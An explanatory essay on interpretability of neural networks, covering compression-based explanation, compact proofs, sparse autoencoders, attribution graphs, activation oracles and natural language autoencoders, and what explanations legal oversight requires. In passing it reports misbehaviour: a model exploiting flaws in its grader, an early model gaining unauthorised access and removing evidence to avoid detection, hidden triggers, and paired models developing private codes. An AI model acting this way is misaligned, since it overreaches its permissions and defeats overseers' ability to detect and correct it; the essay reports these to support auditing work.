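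These numbers depend on the code. In a programming language with a built-in "max" function, the short rule takes 8 characters instead of 24. The choice of code matters less as the data grow. For whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the table would take ten million bits, so the difference between a 64-bit rule and a 192-bit rule would be negligible.

A large language model is already a very short description of its own behavior. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, yet it determines the scores for the next token after each of about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens. An account of the model therefore has to be compared with the weights, which are exact, rather than with a table of all those scores, which nobody could write. A trace doesn't compress anything, since it is far longer than the output it leads to.

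### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses compression to define when a pattern exists. It shows six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program drew the same five black bars in each picture and then changed some of the dots at random. This noise left the bars almost perfect in one picture and erased them in another.

Listing such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. For the cleanest picture, describing the bars and listing the few dots that don't fit them takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". In the noisiest picture, describing the bars saves nothing, because the list of exceptions is too long. By this standard the bars are not a real pattern there, even though the program began by drawing them.

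How much noise a pattern can survive depends on how efficiently one encodes the corrections. Identifying one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, so in a picture with 25% noise, listing the 225 wrong dots individually takes 2,250 bits. A better code uses less than half a bit for each dot that follows the rule and two bits for each dot that breaks it. It needs about 730 bits, which is 170 fewer than the 900 needed to record every dot directly, and those 170 can be used to describe the bars. Someone who knew only the first method would wrongly conclude that the picture contains no pattern.

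Dennett also imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts that it often fails. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a complicated rule that fails only 5% of the time. Both get rich. Brown says his pattern is more real, and Jones replies that Brown must work much harder for each bet. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them is right. A two-part code could rank their rules by total length, but it would not count Brown's extra work.

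His other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. The game resembles a fully recorded network in that nothing is hidden and anyone can calculate the next state without error. In principle, one could build a computer out of these cells that plays chess, though it might need around 10^13 of them.

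A person who watched the cells without suspecting that the pattern was playing chess would learn almost nothing. Someone who guessed this could predict what comes next by looking for a good move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. These predictions are more likely to be wrong than a full calculation, because the program may play badly and stray cells may break the machine.

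The philosopher Tyler Millhouse objects that compressibility is not enough. According to a research brief from the Santa Fe Institute, he argues that it leaves out the interpretation that data often need, such as the steps that turn a brain scanner's readings into a map of activity. In the Game of Life, somebody has to specify which arrangements of cells stand for which chess moves. If that translation were as long as the record itself, the description "it is playing chess" would be short only because we had not counted the translation, as with complicated alignment maps.

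### Proofs that use an explanation and proofs that do not

If explaining a network means compressing it, understanding a network should reduce the work needed to establish facts about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task much like the small network's. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

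The researchers first worked out how the models do it. A transformer's attention step determines how much each number in the input contributes to the output. In these models, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest dominates, and the model then copies what it attends to.

Next they proved lower limits on each model's accuracy. Each proof has two parts. A mathematical argument shows that a certain calculation on the weights can never give a figure higher than the model's true accuracy. A computer then carries out that calculation for one model. The calculation is much longer than the argument, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the calculation. They devised 102 strategies, which fall into three groups:

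| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy proved | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | Nothing about the mechanism | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Check simpler inputs only | The model's separate pathways | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Best of the shortest proofs | Also how attention grows with size | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |

The first proof checks all 16.8 million inputs. The second uses a property of transformers of this kind. If a model is right on certain simpler inputs, each built from at most three different numbers in the original input, it must be right on the original input too. The shortest proofs also group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst of them is present. The last column gives the number of values one would still have to measure to describe the model's behavior completely, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure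 hold.

Running every input shows exactly how often the model is right, but not why. It takes about 140 trillion operations, roughly as many as the 70-billion-weight model performs on a text of 1,000 tokens. The proof in the middle takes four million times fewer operations and establishes an accuracy less than five percentage points lower, but it is possible only because someone understood part of the mechanism. Understanding also mattered among proofs of the same kind. The more closely a model's attention followed the simple pattern, the higher the accuracy that the shortest proofs could establish for it.

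The proven accuracy falls to 70.2%, even though the models are just as accurate as before, because a short proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it does not explain. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices (grids of weights), each made up of a simple pattern plus small leftovers. In the actual models, the leftovers hardly matter. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to allow for the worst way the leftovers could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof established nothing useful. To show that the leftovers stay harmless, they had to multiply the matrices out, which a short proof is meant to avoid.

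They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, part of what makes a network reliable has no short explanation, even when its main mechanism does. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

The experiment shows that understanding a mechanism can make proofs shorter. It gives less support to the idea that searching for short proofs produces understanding, since Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The models also had only one layer, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models.

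Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace the "straightforward explanation" of an output, and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. They accept it as a valid explanation because it follows real causes inside the model step by step and makes testable claims. But they don't think it is a good one, because it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. Sober took a similar view of the list of molecules in Putnam's peg.

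### Short descriptions as a training target

Researchers have also tried to produce short descriptions automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) ask how many bits are needed to send the activations in this form.

Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It has 768 activations per token at the point they consider, so sending them directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. If the activations are instead described using 65 entries from a dictionary of 25,000, each entry takes about 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits to give its strength, for a total of 1,405 bits.

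Using fewer entries at a time does not always save bits. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and only one is active at a time. By the paper's formula, naming that entry and its strength takes about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies two numbers that the formula adds.) The comparison with the 1,405-bit version is rough, since that version loses about 7% of the variation in the activations, and none of the figures includes the bits needed to store the dictionary.

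In an experiment on handwritten digits, the shortest description used pen strokes that many digits share. Descriptions with fewer active entries used shapes close to whole digits, and those with more used small fragments.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for short descriptions of a network's weights instead of its activations. They note that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. Their method, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights. It favors simple components and tries to use as few as possible on each input. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, one component should hold that fact, even if it is spread over several layers. Removing that component should not change the network's output on inputs unrelated to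 the sky. The method recovered, with small errors, the mechanisms of three toy networks that the researchers already understood.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split its 24 main weight matrices into parts of the simplest possible kind. The model used about 10,000 of these parts overall, but on average it needed only 205 of them (2.1%) at each position in a text.

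This shortens the account of each step much more than the account of the whole model. Each part contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix it comes from, so 10,000 parts contain between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices. But 205 parts contain fewer than 800,000, less than 3% of the weights in those matrices.

The parts don't capture everything the model does. When the researchers kept only the parts they judged necessary at each position, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. They also searched for damaging ways to switch off the parts they had judged unnecessary. The damage was limited after 20 steps, but after 160 the output bore little relation to the original model's. Some parts that look unnecessary one at a time therefore matter in combination.

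One of their case studies shows how easily a short account can mislead. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. The researchers found 14 parts that produce this prediction when everything else is switched off. But this 14-part account failed completely when a search procedure chose which of the other parts to leave on. An account built to withstand such choices needed 162 parts for the even shorter text "< u", which is a lot for a task as simple as closing a bracket.

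Bushnaq and colleagues say they use this strict test to rule out a decomposition that is only a giant lookup table and explains nothing. Someone could invent a separate component for every text in the training data, each designed to produce the right output on its own. Every run would then need only one component, and the components could be made without looking inside the network. A two-part code would reveal the problem because it counts all the components. The strict test would reveal it too, because leaving on the components invented for other texts would ruin the output.

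The test can also be too strict, rejecting an account that is right for every practical purpose because a search procedure can exploit random interference from parts that normally do almost nothing. Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty with leftovers that are harmless in practice but not in the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues have no full solution, but they suggest testing the combinations that people might realistically want to switch off.

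They are also unsure which description to shorten. Their method shortens the list of weights that a model uses on an input, but they want a short description of the computation, including the nonlinear steps where parts affect each other. They know of no general measure of how simple a computation is. As the small network shows, a list of weights can be very short and still not explain what the weights compute.

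### Behavior that may have no short account

All these methods assume that a short description exists. Lillicrap and Kording doubt this for the most interesting networks, and they explain why by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, although people have long tried to distill the game into books. The rules of good play in Go seem to be heavy-tailed, meaning that any small set of them leaves out much of what a strong player knows.

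They think the difficulty comes from the world that networks learn about. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so stating them means listing them. People can recognize perhaps 30,000 kinds of objects and know many such things about each. A network that matched people's knowledge would have to contain a similar list, and an account of the network short enough to read would have to leave out most of that list.

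As evidence, Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet did not readily shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks were not readable. This result, the state of the art in 2019, shows only that nobody had found a shorter version. Failed attempts cannot prove that none exists, because no program can find the shortest description of every possible set of data. They grant that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks, and suggest also looking for a proof that some networks have no compact description.

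They reject the popular hope that a brain or a network might be summarized the way temperature summarizes a gas. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep no record of their past, but a brain cell may be unlike any other, and its connections may reflect everything that has happened to the animal since birth.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strong for the information a network stores but weaker for how the network uses it. The facts about balloons may take up many pages while the method of retrieving any one of them is short. Some behaviors are also easier to summarize than others. Lillicrap and Kording mention the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we turn our heads, which scientists can model well. One network can contain both kinds of behavior, since the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had a simple main mechanism and leftovers that nobody could summarize.

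### Explaining the training instead

Even if a trained network has no short explanation, the process that produced it may have one. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Students understand this code, and engineers can change it to solve new problems. Lillicrap and Kording therefore propose explaining a network by its architecture, its learning rule and the goal it was trained toward. They also say neuroscientists should study how the brain learns before they study how it works.

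An explanation of this kind answers some questions well, including why a network can recognize dogs at all and what to change to get one that recognizes birds. It can even predict strange mistakes, such as GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29.

But the training code is the same whether a network labels a particular photograph a cat or a dog, so it cannot explain why the network gave one answer rather than the other. Gross and colleagues trained all 151 of their models with the same procedure. That procedure does not show that the models attend to larger numbers and copy them, or which of the 16.8 million inputs a given model gets wrong (about 13,000 on average). It also does not show what would happen if someone held one activation at zero.

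The training code is also short partly because it leaves out the data, as Lillicrap and Kording admit. A person who heard the contents and label of every training image read out would not meaningfully understand them as a whole. In a two-part code, the training procedure would be the brief first part and the data would be the enormous second part.

### Short and intelligible are different things

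Go also shows that a short description can be useless to a reader. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game from its rules alone, by playing against itself. The rules, the training code and the random numbers it started from therefore determine all its weights, provided the computers always round the same way. A few pages describe the network exactly, so it is highly compressible in the strict sense. Yet nobody can tell from those pages why it prefers one move to another without running the whole process.

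Dennett mentions a simpler case, the "random" numbers that computers produce with a short program. The numbers look like noise to a reader without the program, but by Dennett's definition they contain a real pattern.

In both cases the description is short but takes a long time to use. "Run every input and count the mistakes" is also a short instruction, so Gross and colleagues measured their proofs by the work involved rather than the length of the program. Jones made the same point when he complained about how hard Brown had to calculate.

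Even a short description that is quick to use can be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish the length of a model's description from the effort needed to interpret its parts, and note that shortening the description may increase that effort. The length depends only on the model and the encoding, while the effort also depends on what the reader already knows. They hope that the two usually decrease together, because the regularities that help a network do a task are often the ones people use to think about it, but they present this as a conjecture. It is plausible for picking the largest number, but much less certain for tasks that networks do better than people.

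Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people be able to understand the parts of a description separately, so that understanding several together takes nothing more than understanding each one. A compressed file does not meet this requirement, because changing one bit near the beginning can alter the meaning of everything after it.

A description that passes the test can be useful even when it is long. A telephone directory barely compresses, but anyone can find a number in it within a minute. An account of all the information about balloons encoded in a language model might be useful in the same way, as long as someone can work out what each entry means and how to look it up.

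## Features, circuits and text as descriptions of language models

Describing what a language model encodes requires units that each stand for one thing. Single neurons rarely do, since many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives superposition as a likely reason, meaning that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so have to spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that each stand for one thing, such as the city of Dallas. Sparse autoencoders are one way to find them. A circuit is a set of features and the ways they affect each other to produce an output.

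To label a feature, people usually read texts on which it is active and guess what the texts have in common, and they often guess wrong. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, one feature becomes active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues thought from sample texts that it marked any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A label such as "harmful request" can't be checked this thoroughly, because nobody can list every harmful request.

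### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. A trace of the run contains every number involved, but none is labeled "Texas".

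The researchers first built a stand-in for the model by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of Haiku that process information at each token. The transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average, and its imitation has a normalized error of about 22%. Errors of this size matter. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest stand-in chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was very confident.

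To study one prompt, the researchers correct the stand-in at each point by adding an error node, which makes up the difference between the stand-in and the real model. They also copy the model's attention pattern, which determines how much information reaches each token from earlier ones. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt. It would do so however badly the features had captured the computation, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. The resulting account also shows no causes for the error nodes, and nobody can interpret them.

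An attribution graph has a node for each active feature and an arrow wherever one feature affects another. The strength of an arrow is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects the two. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input. But the graph leaves out inactive features, which sometimes matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names switch them off. Explaining why the model invents an answer therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin. Van Fraassen thought every why-question contains this kind of contrast.

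Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping the nodes that most influence the output. Their usual setting removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. A completeness score measures how much of the input to a graph's important nodes the graph accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, and cutting it to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58.

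A person then sorts the remaining features into groups. Several features in the Dallas graph concern Texas, including one that is active on texts about Texan law and government. The researchers grouped them as "Texas", which discards differences that could matter on another prompt. Grouping is necessary because features are often narrower than the concepts in an explanation. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no single feature active on all twelve.

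In the simplified graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". An arrow also runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the stand-in works out the answer in two steps and uses a memorized shortcut at the same time.

### Checking the graph on the real model

To test whether Haiku does the same, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in Haiku itself. Turning down the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The experiment resembles an interchange intervention, although it changes selected features and adjusts their strength.

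*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats this test as the best standard available. The features belong to the stand-in, but the answer "Sacramento" came from the real model, so the test could have exposed a wrong account. The paper doesn't discuss one weakness of the test. When the researchers turn a feature down, they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which may put the model in a state that no ordinary input produces. Such states can mislead, as in the example of the copying network with an unused unit.

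Ameisen and colleagues found that the corrected stand-in predicts the effects of a change fairly well one layer later but much worse many layers later. The stand-in's structure can also differ from the model's. On a prompt that asks which country Copenhagen is in, a stand-in with separate features for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version reduces such chains to a single step. If the model does contain the chain, the cross-layer version describes the wrong mechanism.

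Lindsey and colleagues report that, by their own judgment, their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One of the failures concerns a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly chose (B), 1945. According to the graph, it chose B because of a feature that is active on text following "(B)". That is true, but it doesn't explain how the model recognized 1945 as the right answer. This seems to have happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In another case, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not find out what led the model to refuse.

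### Tools that answer questions about activations

A trained researcher often needs an hour or two to understand one graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement for the general public, says that such tools "don't speak for themselves". Other researchers have therefore trained language models to read activations and describe them in English.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a tool of this kind that answers questions. They insert activations from one model into the prompt of a second, the oracle, and ask it a question such as "Is this statement true?" The oracle starts as a copy of the first model and is trained on about a million example questions with known answers, such as which words came just before the activations.

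The hardest tests concerned information that appeared nowhere in the text. The researchers used models that other people had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In a test with hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. The researchers also trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave them only a person's name. Asked for something like that person's favorite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Haiku 35%. (The low scores are partly the fault of the test, because the models themselves often failed when the researchers rephrased the questions.)

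Oracles were not trained to express uncertainty and rarely do, and Karvonen and colleagues report that they frequently guess wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle could reach a correct answer by reconstructing the original text from the activations and then answering from the text, as any reader might. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found signs that such tools draw on their own knowledge instead of the activations they are supposed to describe.

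The question itself can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles and found that rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names.

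### Turning activations into text and back

The main method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation without being given a question about it. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns the activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair when the prediction is close to the original. For three Claude models, the predictions captured between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations.

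This reward does not require readable English, and in early experiments some texts degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions got better. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbalizer on summaries by Claude, which had read the original text and guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at that point. They acknowledge that training on these guesses introduces unknown biases.

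The texts have nevertheless led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original languages.

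Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents that had to investigate a model with a hidden aim. The model had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with the tool could discover this without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the researchers trained the tool on a later layer, however, its texts mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not their common cause.

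Anthropic now uses these tools to examine new models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) recounts a case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The texts described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

### A text can identify an activation without explaining it

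The texts also contain many false statements. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to look for recurring themes and distrust details. Readers can check a claim about the passage against the passage itself, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model believed.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training itself cannot solve this problem, because a text may contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. The small network, whose activations on (3, 5) are 0, 2 and 8, gives an extreme case. Suppose a verbalizer produces the sentence "The network is comparing 3 with 5 in order to select the larger." This is account A, which the interventions refuted, but a reconstructor given the rules can still recover all three activations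 perfectly because the sentence contains both inputs.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measures how much individual claims matter to the reconstruction. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative in texts from a published tool for Qwen, an open model. Only about 2% of 1,517 changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. Still, the result suggests that a text can score well by getting the general subject right, even if the details it adds are wrong.

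Dingeto found another problem in small artificial tests, where he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false word reliably stood for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own tools by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. This is evidence against codes that rely on odd spellings or punctuation, but a code in which "red" means blue could survive translation, because "rouge" would carry the same false information. A better test is to give the text to a separately trained reconstructor. When Dingeto did this, the false words lost most of their effect and the true ones kept theirs.

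Researchers have had some success in making the texts more truthful. Bazzani and Mossing made the checkable claims more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague instead. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that standard training makes the texts more useful for predicting behavior but also adds more and more unsupported details. They limited these details by having the text convey a range of possible activations instead of a single one.

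A more basic limitation is that the texts seldom mention the causes of a model's behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) examined which changes to a prompt would change a model's behavior. It found that tools for reading activations did not improve predictions beyond what one could infer from the conversation. When a change did alter the behavior, the texts explicitly mentioned the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

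Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result. They gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, and tried to tell from the texts whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improved design helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have happened otherwise. One would expect this from the small network, where the value 2 in Y2 doesn't show that the output would fall to 4 if Y2 were 0, because that depends on the rule for the last step.

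The reconstructor can be used to test some claims. When Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, the verbalizer's text indicated a plan to end the line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the text to fit "mouse" instead, then used the reconstructor to convert both versions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, and the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. The result supports the claim that the activation influences the rhyme, but it does not settle whether the activation should be called a "plan".

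### Valid explanations and good ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who value compression in explanations, separate whether an account is a mechanistic explanation from how good it is. A valid mechanistic explanation has to concern the trained network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, follow causes step by step, and make claims that an experiment could refute. To judge quality, they collect virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify many observations. Another virtue, from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary, which means that changing the explanation's details would stop it from accounting for the facts.

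The table applies some of these standards to a trace (read together with the network's rules), the Dallas graph, and a text from a natural language autoencoder.

| Standard | Trace | Dallas graph | Text report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to real things in the network | Yes | Largely, judging by the interventions | Uncertain |
| Follows causes step by step | Yes | Yes, with gaps for attention and errors | No |
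| Experiments could refute it | Yes | Yes | Some claims |
| Simple | No | Yes, after pruning and grouping | Yes |
| Unifies many cases | No | A few related prompts | Rarely |
| Hard to vary | Yes | In its main steps | Often not |

By these standards, the graph is a valid but incomplete explanation. It is a better explanation than the trace because it correctly predicts the new answer when one state is replaced with another. Even an accurate text report is not a mechanistic explanation, because it describes a state but leaves out the steps before and after it. Dingeto's experiment in effect tests whether such reports are hard to vary, and most of their details failed the test. A report can still be good evidence for an explanation, as in the Russian case, where the explanation was the faulty training data.

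### More modest aims

In late 2025, Neel Nanda announced that his interpretability team at Google DeepMind had changed direction. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described work on tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models and let researchers measure whether a method helps. His first example was research at Anthropic on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested. Under this approach, a method can succeed without explaining the whole network, and a simple method is preferable if it works. For example, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle could detect when a model was making something up, but simply prompting a model also worked well.

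Researchers at Anthropic have described their own methods as provisional. In the Dallas study, Lindsey and colleagues called attribution graphs a "stepping stone" and thought they would quite likely publish significantly different methods later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend natural language autoencoders mainly for audits, where people can draw hypotheses from the texts and test them with more resource-intensive methods. They acknowledge that the texts cannot show which algorithms a model uses.

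Google DeepMind's change is a decision about where to direct effort and doesn't show that complete accounts are impossible. It is still some evidence, because the company has full access to its own models and has built large sets of tools for studying them, such as Gemma Scope 2.

### Why some still want complete accounts

A method that captures only part of a model's computation can find a problem, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they examined a model with their graphs and saw nothing dangerous, this would be only modest evidence of safety, because they would probably have missed the relevant computation. The audit that depended on the choice of layer showed that text reports have the same weakness. Establishing that nothing else inside a model affects some behavior would require an account that leaves very little out. Parameter decomposition,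 which divides up a model's weights, is one attempt at such an account.

A model may also use information that it cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers, which are phrases that make a model misbehave because someone trained it to. A model may be unable to report its trigger even when other methods can detect it. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model could have the same limitation.

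Studying mechanisms can also lead to explanations that nobody would have thought to test. Most people would add 36 and 59 by adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Haiku uses one set of features to estimate the size of the sum and another to find its last digit, then combines them. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the size was still roughly right but the last digit was wrong. A test for carrying alone would have shown that Haiku doesn't carry, but not how it adds instead. Lindsey and colleagues expect mechanisms to become harder to guess in advance as models become more capable.

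People need to check text reports against other evidence, and this work provides it. In one test, a calculation tool wrongly returned 492, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph confirmed this and showed that the earlier result had influenced the answer more than the tool's result had.

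The main argument on the other side also comes from the Dallas study. Its most consistent finding was complexity, even in simple tasks, and Lindsey and colleagues think only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. If so, people would need software to search a complete account, and they would still have to decide what to look up.

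## What level of description oversight needs

The information an overseer needs from a record depends on what they have to decide. An overseer is a person or body that must judge, correct, restrict or answer for an AI system, such as a court, a regulator, an outside evaluator or the company that built it. Overseers ask different questions, each with its own contrast between what the system did and some alternative.

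| Question | Contrast | What usually answers it | When a trace is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the affected person contest the decision? | This result rather than the one different data would have given | The data used, and how changes to them would alter the result | To settle which calculation took place |
| Did an improper factor cause it? | This decision rather than the one in the same case without the factor | A rerun that changes only that factor | If the rules forbid any use of the factor, or other data stand in for it |
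| What was the system trying to do? | This action rather than another it could have taken | Aims and beliefs, tested by changing the evidence | If its stated reasons may not match its internal state |
| What change would prevent a repeat? | A repeat as things stand rather than none after the change | The surroundings, instructions or training that made the difference | If the repair is to the network's insides |
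| Will it do this on untested inputs? | Inputs that lead to the behavior rather than inputs that do not | A rule or mechanism that covers the whole class | To find the mechanism and confirm it |

Overseers cannot answer these questions from a trace alone, because it does not show what the model would have done under different conditions. But a trace can help them show that a proposed answer is false.

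### Contesting a decision

An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a bad risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on her case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

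The company gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The score showed very good credit, yet the refusal was apparently based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough, but the company gave no further explanation. CK then asked a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling, which meant the court had to decide what a sufficient explanation would contain.

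An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value each item contributed, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert thought CK could not understand her profile without the formula, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour's (2024) advisory opinion to the EU court. The expert also wanted her to see at least 25 comparable profiles of other people, including their identities, to check that the company was telling the truth.

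The EU court disagreed, ruling that the company must explain to CK "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, even if the calculation is complex. But a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

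A trace is close to a detailed description of every step, so the judgment bears directly on whether a trace explains a decision. However, it settles only a point of law, and only for people affected by a decision. The court reasoned that they need the explanation so that they can give their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. An engineer looking for a mistake in the formula would need the expert's list.

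The court's suggestion is sensible, but a company could satisfy it in a misleading way. Suppose a lender gives one point for every €1,000 of yearly income and five for every year at the current address, takes off 15 points for living in a certain district, and refuses anyone with fewer than 40. An applicant from that district earns €30,000 and has lived there for two years, so she gets 30 + 10 − 15, or 25 points. The lender could truthfully tell her any of these things:

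- With an income of €45,000, you would have got the loan.
- With five years at your address, you would have got the loan.
- With an address in another district, you would have got the loan.

Only the last factor gives her much to complain about, and a lender that could choose which factor to mention would probably mention her income. An overseer therefore must be able to ask about factors that the explanation leaves out.

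The statement about the district is also ambiguous. If we change only the district in the formula, she scores 40 points and gets the loan. But if she moved, her years at the address would also go back to zero, and she would score 30 points and be refused. Changing only the district shows whether it counted against her, while also resetting her years at the address shows whether moving would help.

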